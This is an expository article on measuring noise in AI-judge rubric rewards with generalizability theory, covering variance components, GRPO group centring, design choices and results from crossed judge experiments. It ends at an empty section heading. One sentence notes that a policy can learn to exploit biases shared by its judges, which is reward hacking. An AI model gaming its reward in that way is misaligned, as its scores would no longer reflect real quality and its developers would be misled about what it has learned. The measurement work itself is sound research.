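# Decomposing noise in AI-judged rewards with generalizability theory

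## AI-judged rewards and the vocabulary of generalizability theory

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several responses to a request, each response gets a score, and the training algorithm makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. When the request is a mathematics problem with a known answer, a short program can score the responses. No such program exists for medical advice or an essay, so developers increasingly use a second language model, the judge, to check each response against a written list of requirements. The judge's score serves as the reward, but it is noisy, meaning that another judge, or the same judge on another run, might have scored the same response differently.

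Schools have dealt with noisy scores for more than a century, because essays need human readers and readers disagree. Generalizability theory is the branch of educational measurement that addresses this problem. Researchers use it to split the variation in a set of scores into parts with different causes, then predict how reliable the scores would be with more readers or more questions. Most of its terms also apply to AI judges, but researchers have to decide anew what counts as signal.

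### From task prompt to reward

Suppose a parent writes that a two-year-old has had a fever of 39.5 °C since last night, and asks what to do. This request is the task prompt. The policy, the model being trained, samples four responses, called rollouts, which together form a group. A rubric for this task prompt lists the criteria a good answer should meet, and the judge gives each rollout a yes or no on each criterion.

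| Criterion | Weight | Rollout A | Rollout B | Rollout C | Rollout D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the warning signs that call for urgent care | 1.0 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Says to dose fever medicine by the child's weight | 0.7 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Suggests writing down temperatures and times | 0.3 | no | no | yes | no |
| Avoids recommending aspirin | 0.9 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Reward | | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
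| Advantage | | 1.39 | 0.42 | −0.56 | −1.25 |

The example is invented, but the weights are the ones that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used in *Rubrics as Rewards* for criteria with the labels "essential", "important", "optional" and "pitfall". They phrase a pitfall positively, so that a response earns the weight by avoiding the mistake. The reward is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight:

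r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here k is the number of criteria, wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the judge finds that criterion satisfied and 0 if not. Rollout A satisfies criteria worth 2.6 out of 2.9, so its reward is 0.90. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between task prompts whose rubrics differ in length. A reward from a single checkable answer is the special case with one criterion of weight 1.

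The last row of the table comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the training method in most of this work. GRPO turns each reward into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where r̄ is the mean reward of the group and s its standard deviation, here 0.55 and 0.25. (Some versions leave out the division by s.) Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Real groups are larger than four: Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 rollouts per task prompt.

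They also tried a shortcut, which they call implicit aggregation. The judge reads the whole rubric at once and returns a single rating from 1 to 10, which the software rescales to between 0 and 1. The developer doesn't have to tune weights, but there is no record of the verdict on each criterion, so nobody can trace a change in the reward to a particular one.

Before rubric rewards, reinforcement learning had worked well for mathematics and code, where answers can be checked. For other tasks, researchers commonly used a reward model trained on human preferences, which tends to give higher scores for superficial features such as length. Rubrics were already used for evaluation, notably in HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. In July 2025, Gunjal and colleagues at the company Scale AI used them for training. For about 20,000 task prompts each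 in medicine and science, OpenAI models wrote rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria based on reference answers. A small judge, GPT-4o mini, then scored the rollouts of a policy with seven billion parameters. Compared with training on a judge's bare 1-to-10 ratings, the best rubric variant scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Part of that gain came from the reference answers. In a separate test on 1,000 HealthBench task prompts, training on bare ratings led to a score of 23.9%, ratings by a judge that saw a reference answer led to 31.7%, and rubrics led to 35.9%, but only 32.0% if they were written without reference answers. Researchers have since applied the method in other domains. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes gains from rubrics even where answers can be checked, because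 a rubric can penalize bad reasoning behind a correct result, and work on rubric rewards continues in papers such as *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026).

### Where the score could have come out differently

Each number in the table depends on choices that a developer could have made differently, such as which judge to use. Rollout B tells the parent to see a doctor "if the child seems very unwell", and the judge accepted this as naming the warning signs. A stricter judge might call it too vague. B's reward would then fall from 0.66 to 0.31 and its advantage from 0.42 to −0.61, so training would discourage the response instead of reinforcing it. The other rollouts' advantages would also change, although their verdicts stay the same. C's, for example, would go from −0.56 to −0.20 because the group mean would drop. A judge that took the same amount off every reward would leave the advantages unchanged,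 since subtracting the mean removes the difference.

The choice of criteria matters in the same way. Another author might have left out the line about writing down temperatures. C would then score 0.35 instead of 0.41 and D 0.27 instead of 0.24, which cuts the gap between them by more than half. The judge's instructions are another source of variation. "Follow the dosing table on the package" may fail the second criterion if the judge is told to accept only outright statements, but may pass if the judge is told to accept anything that conveys the point. A language model also usually samples its output at random, so a borderline verdict can flip between occasions, which are separate runs of the same judge on the same input.

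These differences affect the trained model. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) kept the rubrics fixed and trained the same policy with each of five judges. The resulting HealthBench scores differed by about as much as training had raised them.

In the literature on rubric rewards, "prompt" can mean either the request the policy responds to or the text that tells the judge how to score. Gunjal and colleagues use it both ways. The two enter the analysis at different places, because rewording the request changes what the policy writes, whereas rewording the judge's text changes only how a finished response is scored. From here on, "task prompt" means the request and "judge instructions" means the text for the judge. The "essay prompt" of the educational literature corresponds to the task prompt.

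### One error term or several

The mathematics of test scores goes back to around 1900. Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025), in *The History of Educational Measurement*, credit the economist Francis Edgeworth with what may be the first discussion of measurement error in test scores, and the psychologist Charles Spearman with the foundations of what became classical test theory. In that theory, an observed score is the sum of a true score and an error, X = T + E. The single term E includes everything that might have made the score come out differently.

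Essay marking was an early difficulty for this model, whose single error term cannot separate a reader's random inconsistency from that reader's stable preferences. In 1912 Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott sent the same two English papers to 200 schools and found marks for a single paper as much as 35 or 40 points apart. Brimi (2011), in *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English*, repeated the exercise with teachers who had trained on a common set of writing traits. The 73 who marked on a 100-point scale gave one essay anything from 50 to 96, though Brimi acknowledges that its subject, abortion, may have widened the spread. Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, provide the most detailed evidence. Fifty-three readers from six fields graded 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-point scale without common standards. Every paper received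 at least five different grades, and the median correlation between two readers was .31. More than half of the variability was random or peculiar to individual readers. The rest reflected some shared agreement on merit and five "schools of thought" that weighed qualities of writing differently.

Generalizability theory replaces E with several error terms, X = T + E₁ + E₂ + …, as described in *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (US National Council on Measurement in Education, 2025). *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2000) gives an example of why this is useful. Students in a California science assessment completed five hands-on tasks, and three raters used a rubric to score all of the answers from 0 to 4. Differences in severity between raters contributed only .003 to the variation in scores, while differences between students contributed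 .298. The largest part, .493, came from students doing well on one task and badly on another, so adding raters would have helped very little. Five tasks with three raters each gave a reliability coefficient of .73. Ten tasks with one rater would give .82, with ten ratings per student instead of fifteen. Brennan attributes the agreement among raters to good training and well-defined rubrics. The essay studies had found the opposite, so the main source of variation needs to be measured in each new setting, including those with AI judges.

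Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser published the first article on generalizability theory in 1963, subtitled "A liberalization of reliability theory". They recast reliability as how well one can generalize from one observation to the universe of observations that would have served equally well. Their 1972 book with Nanda, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, gave the full treatment, and most researchers date the theory from it, according to Brennan and Liao (2020) in *Generalizability Theory References*.

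### The terms, applied to the fever rubric

The *object of measurement* is the thing whose differences count as signal. In a school it is the student. In studies of AI benchmarks it is often a whole system. For example, the textbook chapter *Reliability* from the Stanford AIMS Lab treats language models as the "persons" who take the test. For a rubric reward it is a single response among others to the same task prompt, because GRPO compares rollouts only within a group. A hard task prompt lowers all the rewards in its group together, which does not affect the advantages. We therefore can't infer how reliably a judge ranks rollouts A to D from how reliably it ranks systems.

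A *facet* is a set of similar conditions of measurement, any of which the researcher would accept. The fever rubric has four facets: judge, criterion, judge instructions and occasion. The researcher decides which conditions belong to a facet. Brennan (1992), in the teaching module *Generalizability Theory*, imagines one investigator who admits only college instructors with a doctorate in English as raters, and another who is concerned with high school teachers. Both choices are legitimate, but the two investigators are answering different questions. The same is true of a developer who admits only the strongest current models as judges and one who also admits small, cheap models.

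The *universe score* of rollout B is its average over every admissible combination of judge, criteria, instructions and occasion. The 1972 book describes it, for a person, as the "mean score over all acceptable observations". It replaces the true score, and the different name matters because the average can itself be biased. If all admissible judges favor long answers, the average will also be biased toward them, and more averaging won't expose this. Such a shared bias is a systematic error, and a policy can learn to exploit it, which is called reward hacking. Random error, by contrast, does not depend on the response once its quality is given.

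A *variance component* is the part of the score variance that comes from the object of measurement, one facet, or an interaction between them. The judge component reflects differences in how severe judges are overall. The interaction between judge and response reflects disagreement over which responses are better, as in the stricter reading of rollout B.

Two facets are *crossed* when every condition of one is paired with every condition of the other, and a facet can be crossed with the object of measurement in the same way. In the table, criteria and rollouts are crossed because the judge checked all four rollouts against all four criteria. If a different judge scored each rollout, judges would be *nested* within rollouts. A low score for D could then mean a poor response or a harsh judge, and there would be no way to tell which from the data. Subtracting the group mean would not remove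 the effect of harshness, because harshness would differ between rollouts. Criteria are nested within task prompts by design, because each task prompt has its own rubric.

A facet is *random* if the conditions in use stand for a larger set, and *fixed* if they are the only ones of interest. The criterion facet is random if a language model drafted four criteria and could as well have drafted four others, but fixed if physicians have settled that exactly these four define a good answer. *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2003) shows that fixing a facet moves its interaction with the object of measurement out of the error and into the universe score, which raises reliability. A developer who treats the one judge in use as fixed therefore gets a higher coefficient because that judge's idiosyncratic preferences are counted as signal.

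A generalizability study, or *G-study*, estimates the variance components. For the fever rubric, a researcher might collect 50 rollouts and have three judges check each of them on all four criteria, under two wordings of the instructions and in two runs, which makes 2,400 verdicts. A decision study, or *D-study*, uses the estimated components to predict how a different design would do. It could show whether it is better to use four calls per rollout on four runs of one judge or on one run of each of four judges. The prediction depends on how accurately the components were estimated. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, called the estimation of variance components the theory's "Achilles heel" because the estimates are unstable at the usual sample sizes. The three judges in the fever example are also a small sample of all the judges a developer might have used.

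## A variance model for a rubric reward

The variance model for a full rubric splits each verdict into eight effects. A model with only responses and judges has three, and its arithmetic is short enough to do by hand.

### Four responses and three judges

Suppose three judges each rate the same four responses to one task prompt on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
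| Response 1 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Response 2 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Response 3 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Response 4 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Mean | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

The model for the score that judge j gives to response r is:

X(rj) = μ + ν(r) + ν(j) + ν(rj)

The overall mean μ is 6. The response effect ν(r) is the response's mean minus μ, and the judge effect ν(j), which measures leniency, is the judge's mean minus μ. The last term, ν(rj), is what remains of the score. For response 3 and judge 2, the first three terms add up to 6 − 2 − 1 = 3, but the judge gave a 2, so ν(rj) is −1. Strictly, the effects are defined by averages over all admissible judges and responses, and the table only provides estimates of them.

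All of the unexplained part in this table comes from judges 2 and 3, which disagree about responses 2 and 3. Judge 2 scores response 2 four points higher than response 3, while judge 3 scores them equally.

Analysis of variance turns these distances into mean squares. The distances of the four response means from the overall mean of 6 are 2, 0, −2 and 0. Their squares add up to 8, and multiplying by 3, the number of scores in each mean, gives a sum of squares of 24. Dividing by the degrees of freedom, which is 3 for four responses, gives a mean square of 8. The other rows are calculated the same way.

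| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Variance component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 24 | 3 | 8 | (8 − 0.667) / 3 = 2.44 |
| Judges | 8 | 2 | 4 | (4 − 0.667) / 4 = 0.83 |
| Residual | 4 | 6 | 0.667 | 0.67 |

The last column corrects for the fact that noise in single scores also spreads the means apart. Even if all four responses were equally good, their means would differ a little, and the mean square for responses would on average equal the residual mean square. The textbook chapter from the Stanford AIMS Lab gives the general rule that the expected mean square for the objects of measurement is the residual variance plus the number of scores per object times the component of interest. Subtracting the residual mean square and dividing by the number of scores per object therefore estimates the component.

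With one judge, the error that disturbs rankings is the residual, 0.67. The error that disturbs absolute scores also includes the judge component, 0.83. The two coefficients are therefore:

Eρ² = 2.44 / (2.44 + 0.67) = 0.79

Φ = 2.44 / (2.44 + 0.83 + 0.67) = 0.62

The generalizability coefficient of 0.79 is roughly the expected correlation between the scores of two randomly drawn judges. The dependability coefficient is lower because judge 1 scores responses two points higher than judge 2 on average. This difference matters when deciding whether a response deserves a 7.

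### What subtracting the group mean removes

GRPO subtracts the group mean from each reward, so which of the two coefficients to use depends on how the developer assigns judges to responses. The table below shows each score's distance from the group mean under several assignments.

| Who scores the group | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three judges, averaged | +2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
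| Judge 1 only | +2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Judge 2 only | +2 | +1 | −3 | 0 |
| Judge 3 only | +2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Judge 2 for responses 1 and 4, judge 1 for 2 and 3 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

When one judge scores the whole group, its leniency cancels, so the two-point gap between judges 1 and 2 does not affect the second and third rows. The judges' disagreement over particular responses remains, and it is the only error in Eρ².

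The last row mixes two judges. Response 1 now ties with response 2, and response 3 with response 4, although judges 1 and 2 both rank response 1 above 2 and response 4 above 3. The whole change comes from the judges' difference in severity, because the four scores used happen to contain no interaction. If the developer draws a judge at random for each response from a large pool, judges are nested within responses, and the error variance is σ²(j) + σ²(rj), or 0.83 + 0.67. Φ uses this same error variance, so the rewards have a reliability of 0.62 even though training only uses differences within the group. A scoring service that spreads its requests over several judge models could create this design without anyone choosing it.

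The difficulty of the task prompt, which is part of μ, also cancels. So does a judge's harshness toward medical questions, as long as the same judge scores every response. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) makes the same point about judge instructions: wording that raises all scores cancels in any comparison between items, but matters when someone checks a score against a fixed threshold.

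Some versions of GRPO also divide by the group's standard deviation, which neither coefficient accounts for. All three judges place response 1 two points above the mean, but after the division its advantage is 1.41 under judge 1, 1.07 under judge 2 and 1.63 under judge 3, because the judges spread the other responses differently. But if one judge simply used a wider range of scores than another, the division would remove that difference, which the variance model counts as interaction. Eρ² is therefore exact for mean-centred rewards and approximate for standardized ones.

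### Adding criteria and repeated runs

A rubric adds the criterion facet, and running the judge several times adds occasions. For the verdict of judge j on response r and criterion c in run o, the model becomes:

X(rjco) = μ + ν(r) + ν(j) + ν(c) + ν(rj) + ν(rc) + ν(jc) + ν(rjc) + ε

Every effect has its own variance component. The fever rubric from the previous section provides an example of each.

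| Component | What it reflects | Changes the ranking within a group? |
|---|---|---|
| σ²(r) | Some responses are better than others over all judges and criteria | Yes, as signal |
| σ²(j) | Some judges pass more criteria overall | No |
| σ²(c) | Some criteria are easier to meet, such as not recommending aspirin | No |
| σ²(jc) | One judge is strict about warning signs with every response, another about dosing | No |
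| σ²(rj) | A judge favors certain responses across the whole rubric, perhaps the longer ones | Yes, as error |
| σ²(rc) | Responses have different strengths, so another set of criteria would rank them differently | Yes, as error |
| σ²(rjc) | Judges read one passage differently, such as "if the child seems very unwell" | Yes, as error |
| σ²(residual) | The same judge gives a different verdict on the same input in another run | Yes, as error |

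Occasions enter only through the residual. In a school, "the second occasion" may be a particular Tuesday on which every reader was tired. The second run of one judge has nothing in common with the second run of another, so there is no occasion effect for them to share. (There would be one if a provider changed its models between two rounds of scoring.)

To get the error variance of a reward, suppose that n_j judges check n_c criteria in n_o runs each, and that the reward is the plain average of all the verdicts. Subtracting the group mean removes every term without an r. The remaining effects are averages of independent draws, and the variance of an average is the variance of one draw divided by the number of draws. The reward contains n_j different values of ν(rj), n_c of ν(rc), n_j n_c of ν(rjc), and n_j n_c n_o of the residual. The relative error variance is therefore:

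σ²(δ) = σ²(rj)/n_j + σ²(rc)/n_c + σ²(rjc)/(n_j n_c) + σ²(residual)/(n_j n_c n_o)

The absolute error variance adds the components that shift all responses together:

σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(j)/n_j + σ²(c)/n_c + σ²(jc)/(n_j n_c)

The coefficients have the same form as before:

Eρ² = σ²(r) / (σ²(r) + σ²(δ))  and  Φ = σ²(r) / (σ²(r) + σ²(Δ))

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) uses the same four-term error for benchmarks, with AI systems in place of responses and test questions in place of criteria. Numbers from one setting can't be used in the other, because systems of different generations may differ from each other far more than sixteen rollouts from one policy do.

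Brennan's 1992 teaching module illustrates the formulas with an invented writing test. If we treat students as responses, essay topics as criteria and raters as judges, the variance components are σ²(r) = .25, σ²(c) = .06, σ²(j) = .02, σ²(rc) = .15, σ²(rj) = .04, σ²(jc) = 0, and .12 for the three-way interaction and run noise together. With three criteria and two judges, the relative error is .15/3 + .04/2 + .12/6 = .09, and Eρ² is .25/.34 = .74. The absolute error is .12, and Φ is .68. More than half of the relative error comes from σ²(rc), and adding judges would not reduce that part.

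Real rubrics weight their criteria unequally, which makes the averaging less effective. If the weights add up to 1, the sum of their squares replaces 1/n_c. For the fever rubric this sum is 0.28 instead of 0.25, so its four criteria average out independent errors about as well as three and a half equally weighted ones.

### The wording of the judge's instructions

The wording of the judge's instructions is a further facet, v. It adds the effect ν(v) and its interactions with the other effects to the model. Most of these cancel within a group if every response is judged under the same wordings. The important new error term is σ²(rv)/n_v, where n_v is the number of wordings the developer averages over. It is large if some responses do better under one wording and others under another. The interactions of wording and response with judges and criteria add smaller terms.

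Most developers use one wording. A study with only that wording can't separate how good a response is from how well it suits the phrasing, so both count as signal, and the estimate of σ²(r) actually measures σ²(r) + σ²(rv). Holding the wording fixed makes the scores look more reliable without making them depend less on the wording.

Whether this is a mistake depends on which wordings count as interchangeable. Messing treats wording as random because the author of the instructions could just as well have phrased them differently. The variants in that study ask for the same task and output format and differ only in word choice and sentence structure. Claude Opus 4.6 generated them, and its paraphrases may resemble each other more than independently written instructions would, so Messing regards the resulting variance component as a lower bound. An instruction to accept only outright statements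 and an instruction to accept anything that conveys the point are not interchangeable, because they define different standards. The developer should choose between them instead of averaging over them.

Researchers also differ on whether to treat judges as fixed or random. Messing treats the judge model as fixed, arguing that there is no meaningful population of models to sample from, but treats the interaction between items and judges as random. Anand treats the judges as a random sample, which requires defining the population they come from. For a rubric reward, treating judges as random is more useful if the developer wants the policy to improve by the standards of judges other than the one used in training.

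### What a design cannot separate

In the four-by-three example, each judge scored each response once, so the residual of 0.67 combines stable disagreement between judges with run-to-run noise. If judge 2 gave response 3 a 2 because of a stable disagreement, the next run will produce another 2, but if the score was due to chance, the next run may produce a 4. The coefficients for this design are correct either way, but the remedies differ because repeated runs reduce only the noise. Anand scored everything three times for this reason and notes that "a single-run design cannot compute its own noise floor".

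Repeated runs help only if the judge's reply is sampled anew each time. When a service returns stored replies to identical requests, the noise appears to be zero. Setting the judge's temperature to zero, so that it always picks its most probable next word, has a similar effect. Messing points out that the model's uncertainty between the possible outputs remains but no longer shows in the output. A borderline verdict then comes out the same way each time, and the analysis assigns it to σ²(rjc).

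Using a single judge causes a more serious problem. Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls the general case "the problem of one": when a study includes only one condition of a facet, the facet disappears from the data and its interaction with the object of measurement inflates the apparent signal. Suppose that, of the residual of 0.67 in the example, 0.50 is stable disagreement between judges and 0.17 is run noise. A developer who runs one judge many times on the same responses would then find:

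(2.44 + 0.50) / (2.44 + 0.50 + 0.17) = 0.95

The reliability over judges is still 0.79. The 0.95 figure is higher because a variance of 0.50 has moved from the error to the signal, while the total in the denominator is the same. The 0.95 correctly measures how well the judge agrees with itself.

More data of the same kind do not help. Brennan gives the example of a testing program that reports high correlations between two raters in many separate analyses, each with a different single essay topic. Every one of these correlations is inflated in the same way, and so is their average. Similarly, a developer who measures the self-consistency of five judges separately, and never compares their scores for the same response, learns nothing about σ²(rj). A small additional study in which at least two judges score the same responses can provide an approximate value for this missing component, even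 with far fewer responses than the main study.

The remaining difficulty comes from the way many developers call the judge. The formula divides the run noise by n_c because it assumes that the error on one criterion is independent of the error on the next. This is plausible if the judge checks each criterion in a separate call. If one call grades the whole rubric, the judge writes its later verdicts with the earlier ones in view, and a misreading at the start can affect all of them. The model then needs another term, for noise that all verdicts in a call share:

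σ²(rjo)/(n_j n_o)

This term doesn't contain n_c, so a longer rubric doesn't reduce it. A developer with only one run can't distinguish it from σ²(rj) and may mistake a passing error for a lasting preference of the judge.

Shared errors can more than double the error variance of a human rater's average score. Huebner, Skar and Huang, in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory* (2025), analyzed texts by 419 Norwegian schoolchildren. The same two raters scored every text on eight scales, such as organization, vocabulary and spelling. Errors on different scales were only weakly correlated (.02 to .32). But we calculate from the published variances and covariances that one rater's error variance for the plain average of the eight scales is about .053, compared with .023 if the errors had been independent. The weak correlations add up because eight scales form 28 pairs. A language model's errors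 within a call may be more or less correlated than a trained rater's, so a developer who assumes independence should check it.

When a judge returns a single overall rating, as in the implicit aggregation of Gunjal and colleagues, the criterion facet is hidden. A study of such ratings can estimate σ²(rj) and run noise, but not how much the ranking depends on the choice of criteria.

### Criteria that belong to one task prompt

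Three judges and four responses are too few for a useful estimate, so researchers have to pool many groups. The judges can be the same throughout, but responses and criteria are nested within task prompts, which merges some effects. The analysis can't separate a criterion's general difficulty from its interaction with the task prompt, so it has a single component for both. This isn't a problem within a group, because all the responses are scored on the same criteria.

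The model should include an effect for each task prompt and use only the variance of responses within task prompts in the numerator. Without that effect, the analysis would count differences between easy and hard task prompts as signal. If we add a variance of 3 between task prompts to the four-by-three example, Eρ² with one judge rises from 0.79 to 0.89, although no judge has become better at ranking the responses within a group. The resulting reliability is an average over groups. A group of nearly identical rollouts has a smaller σ²(r) and thus a lower reliability than this average, even with the same judge.

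The formulas above treat the criteria as random. If the developer treats them as fixed instead, σ²(rc)/n_c moves from the error to the signal:

Eρ² = (σ²(r) + σ²(rc)/n_c) / (σ²(r) + σ²(rc)/n_c + σ²(rj)/n_j + [σ²(rjc) + σ²(residual)/n_o]/(n_j n_c))

Treating a facet as fixed raises Eρ² from .74 to .88 in Brennan's writing test, even though the scores are the same. Huebner and colleagues analyzed the Norwegian texts both ways and found a Φ of .89 with random scales and .95 with fixed scales. They add that nobody should treat a facet as fixed solely to increase reliability.

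Their data also show why the choice is hard. After correction for measurement error, the pupils' scores for organization and sentence construction correlated perfectly, so either scale could have replaced the other. Spelling correlated only .57 to .65 with the other seven scales. A set of scales with less weight on spelling would have ranked the pupils differently, and the authors suggest that teachers of a second language might well have drawn up a set with more weight on grammar. We can't tell from the data whether such a set would be a second sample from the same universe or a measure of something else, because that depends on the purpose of the assessment.

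Language models drafted the rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues used for training, so the random analysis fits them better. Reporting both coefficients takes almost no extra work because they use the same components, and the difference between them shows how much the ranking depends on the particular list of criteria.

An intermediate approach treats the criteria as fixed but gives each its own variance components, along with the covariances between them. This multivariate analysis can account for unequal weights. The error variance of the reward is the sum, over all pairs of criteria, of the product of their weights and the covariance of their errors. The approach suits a rubric that many responses share, but a rubric written for a single task prompt usually has too few responses to estimate so many quantities.

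### Estimating the components

With complete data, the mean squares are sufficient for larger designs too. For responses crossed with judges and criteria, Brennan's module gives:

σ²(r) = [MS(r) − MS(rj) − MS(rc) + MS(rjc)] / (n_j n_c)

The subtractions can produce negative estimates. In the four-by-three example, if every score from judge 1 had been one point lower and every score from judge 2 one point higher, all three judges would have the same mean. The mean square for judges would then be zero, and the estimated component would be (0 − 0.667)/4 = −0.17. A variance cannot be negative, so the estimate only means that the true component is probably small compared with the noise. Researchers usually replace it with zero.

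Many recent studies use restricted maximum likelihood (REML) instead. It finds the non-negative variance components that make the observed scores most probable, while accounting for the means also being estimates. When the data are complete and no estimates are negative, it gives the same answers as the mean squares. Its main advantage is that it also works when scores are missing, whereas the simple formulas assume equal numbers in every cell. Missing scores are common with language models. Anand, for example, lost a judge from part of the study because it returned empty replies too often. Smith and Kline (2025) explain in *Unbalanced and Missing Data Generalizability Analyses* that data with gaps are less straightforward to analyze.

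REML routinely estimates a small component as exactly zero. Messing advises reporting these zeros openly and mentions Bayesian methods, which start from a prior distribution for each component, as a way to avoid them. In Messing's simulations, the average bias of REML was below 5% for every component once a study had more than 1,000 observations. The estimates also stayed within 9% of the true values on average when some items were more ambiguous than others, and therefore more sensitive to both wording and judge. The model does not allow for such differences between items.

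A single study can be inaccurate even when the average bias is small. The four-by-three example gives an Eρ² of 0.79 for one judge, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.21 to 0.98 under the usual assumption of normally distributed effects. Pooling groups narrows the interval quickly. With 500 groups of eight responses, the estimate of σ²(r) has 3,500 degrees of freedom. With only three judges, however, the judge component has two, no matter how many responses they score. Φ is therefore usually harder to estimate than Eρ² when the panel is small, but a developer doesn't need Φ if the same judges score the whole group.

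### Yes-or-no verdicts

Rubric judges mostly give yes-or-no verdicts, which we can code as 1 and 0. Researchers often apply the model to these numbers as if they were ordinary scores, which amounts to a linear model for the probability of a yes, p. As the Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter shows, the variance of the run noise is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when yes and no are equally likely but only 0.06 when the judge says yes 94% of the time. A judge's noise is therefore larger on borderline criteria than on obvious ones, and the residual component is an average over them.

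The alternative is a logistic model, in which the effects add on the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, the same change in p is larger near 0 or 1. A rise from 50% to 54% adds 0.16 to the log-odds, while a rise from 94% to 98% adds 1.14.

The choice between a linear and a logistic model can change the shares of variance considerably. Messing analyzed safety verdicts by three judges, 94% of which were "safe". The interaction between items and judges made up 44% of the random variance in the linear model and 87% in the logistic model, while the residual fell from 28% to 2%. In a second set of judgments, where the judges compared two texts, the interaction made up 38% in both models. The interaction was the largest component in the logistic analysis of both sets, but percentages from the two models are hardly comparable.

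There is a strong argument for using the linear model for a rubric reward, because the reward is itself an average of zeros and ones. The model's variance components describe the variation that the training algorithm receives, and the formulas for σ²(δ) apply directly. The logistic model is better suited to describing the judges themselves, since its effects depend less on how often the answer is yes.

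Under the logistic model, group centring also cannot fully remove the effect of a judge's severity. Suppose one judge is uniformly stricter than another by one unit of log-odds. A response that meets a criterion with a probability of 95% under the lenient judge drops to 87% under the strict one, a loss of 8 percentage points, while a borderline response drops from 50% to 27%, a loss of 23. Subtracting the group mean cannot cancel these unequal losses, so part of what looks like pure severity on the log-odds scale becomes interaction in the reward. This happened to rollout B in the fever example, where a stricter reading changed the one borderline verdict and left the others unchanged.

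It also means the components change as the policy improves. When rollouts begin to pass most criteria, p(1 − p) shrinks, but so do the differences between responses, which are the signal. Messing warns that shares of variance on the probability scale do not carry over from one rate of "yes" verdicts to another. A developer who estimates Eρ² on rollouts from the start of training would need to estimate it again on later ones.

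## Crossed experiments that measure where judge scores vary

Researchers estimate variance components by having judges score the same responses under every combination of several conditions. Most of these experiments use safety verdicts, benchmark ratings, student essays or travel plans, and few concern rubric rewards. They show which conditions can matter and how to measure their effects, but they are only a rough guide to how much noise there is in a training run.

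### Safety verdicts under 360 conditions

Messing's study is the most detailed. It uses AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that tests whether models give unsafe answers. Four models each answered 36 test prompts, and Messing dropped three refusals, leaving 141 answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged each answer as safe or unsafe under five wordings of the instructions and at three temperatures, with eight runs of every combination, so each answer has 360 verdicts. The object of measurement is an answer together with its test prompt, which Messing calls an item.

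| Source of variation | Share of the variance of one verdict | Share of the variance of the benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| Items within a hazard category | 18% | 20.8% |
| Item-by-judge interaction | 43.9% | 16.7% |
| Judge severity | about 1% | 43.8% |
| Wording-by-judge interaction | about 1% | 12.4% |
| Item-by-wording interaction | 4% | under 5% |
| Residual, including run noise | 28% | under 1% |

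For a single verdict, the largest component is disagreement between judges over particular items (the item-by-judge interaction). Wording and temperature each contribute less than 5%. The item-by-judge interaction is also the largest component in the logistic model discussed above.

The last column comes from a later version of the study, which breaks down the variance of the average over all items. (We calculated the two 1% figures in the middle column from the published shares.) Averaging over 141 items removes nearly all of the run noise and much of the disagreement over particular items. But a lenient judge is lenient on all 141, so severity goes from the smallest source of error to the largest. The middle column is more relevant to a rubric reward, which scores a single response. Even that column can't be used to calculate Eρ² for a GRPO group, though, because the items differ in their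 test prompts as well as their answers.

The three judges differ in capability, so their disagreement might only reflect mistakes by the weaker ones. To test this, Messing had nine judges score the same 24 safety items. The item-by-judge interaction made up 60.6% of the variance among three leading proprietary models, 28.3% among three open-weight models and 23.8% among the original three, so stronger judges did not agree more. The interaction's share also varies considerably with the sample of items, since it was 43.9% for the original three judges on the full set.

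Messing used the components to project the standard error of the benchmark average for 360 possible designs. Three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% compared with one judge and one wording, at nine times the cost. Adding the remaining two wordings and running everything eight times would reduce the error by only a further 5% and cost 120 times as much as the simplest design. Repeated runs may still be useful for a reward, because these projections concern an average over 141 items, in which the run noise has already mostly cancelled, whereas the residual is 28% of the variance of a single verdict.

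In a separate audit, nine people and three AI judges classified 50 answers about state institutions for propaganda. Messing ran the judges in 45 configurations, each a combination of judge, wording and temperature. A single configuration matched the human majority 76.3% of the time on average, and the combined verdict of all configurations matched it 80.2% of the time. Accuracy was 100% on the third of the items where the configurations disagreed least, 78.6% on the middle third, and 54.6% on the third where they disagreed most. A developer could therefore use disagreement to decide which verdicts a person should check. Some of the items with high disagreement may be ambiguous, in which case the human majority is also less certain.

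Noise in a benchmark also gives an advantage to developers who submit several variants and report only the best score, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly due to luck. In a simulation based on ratings of political ideology, a developer who did this with ten variants gained 0.26 points on a scale from 1 to 5. In a similar simulation for the safety benchmark, the gain was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging over several judges and wordings reduced the advantage by up to 46%.

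### Five models that judge one another

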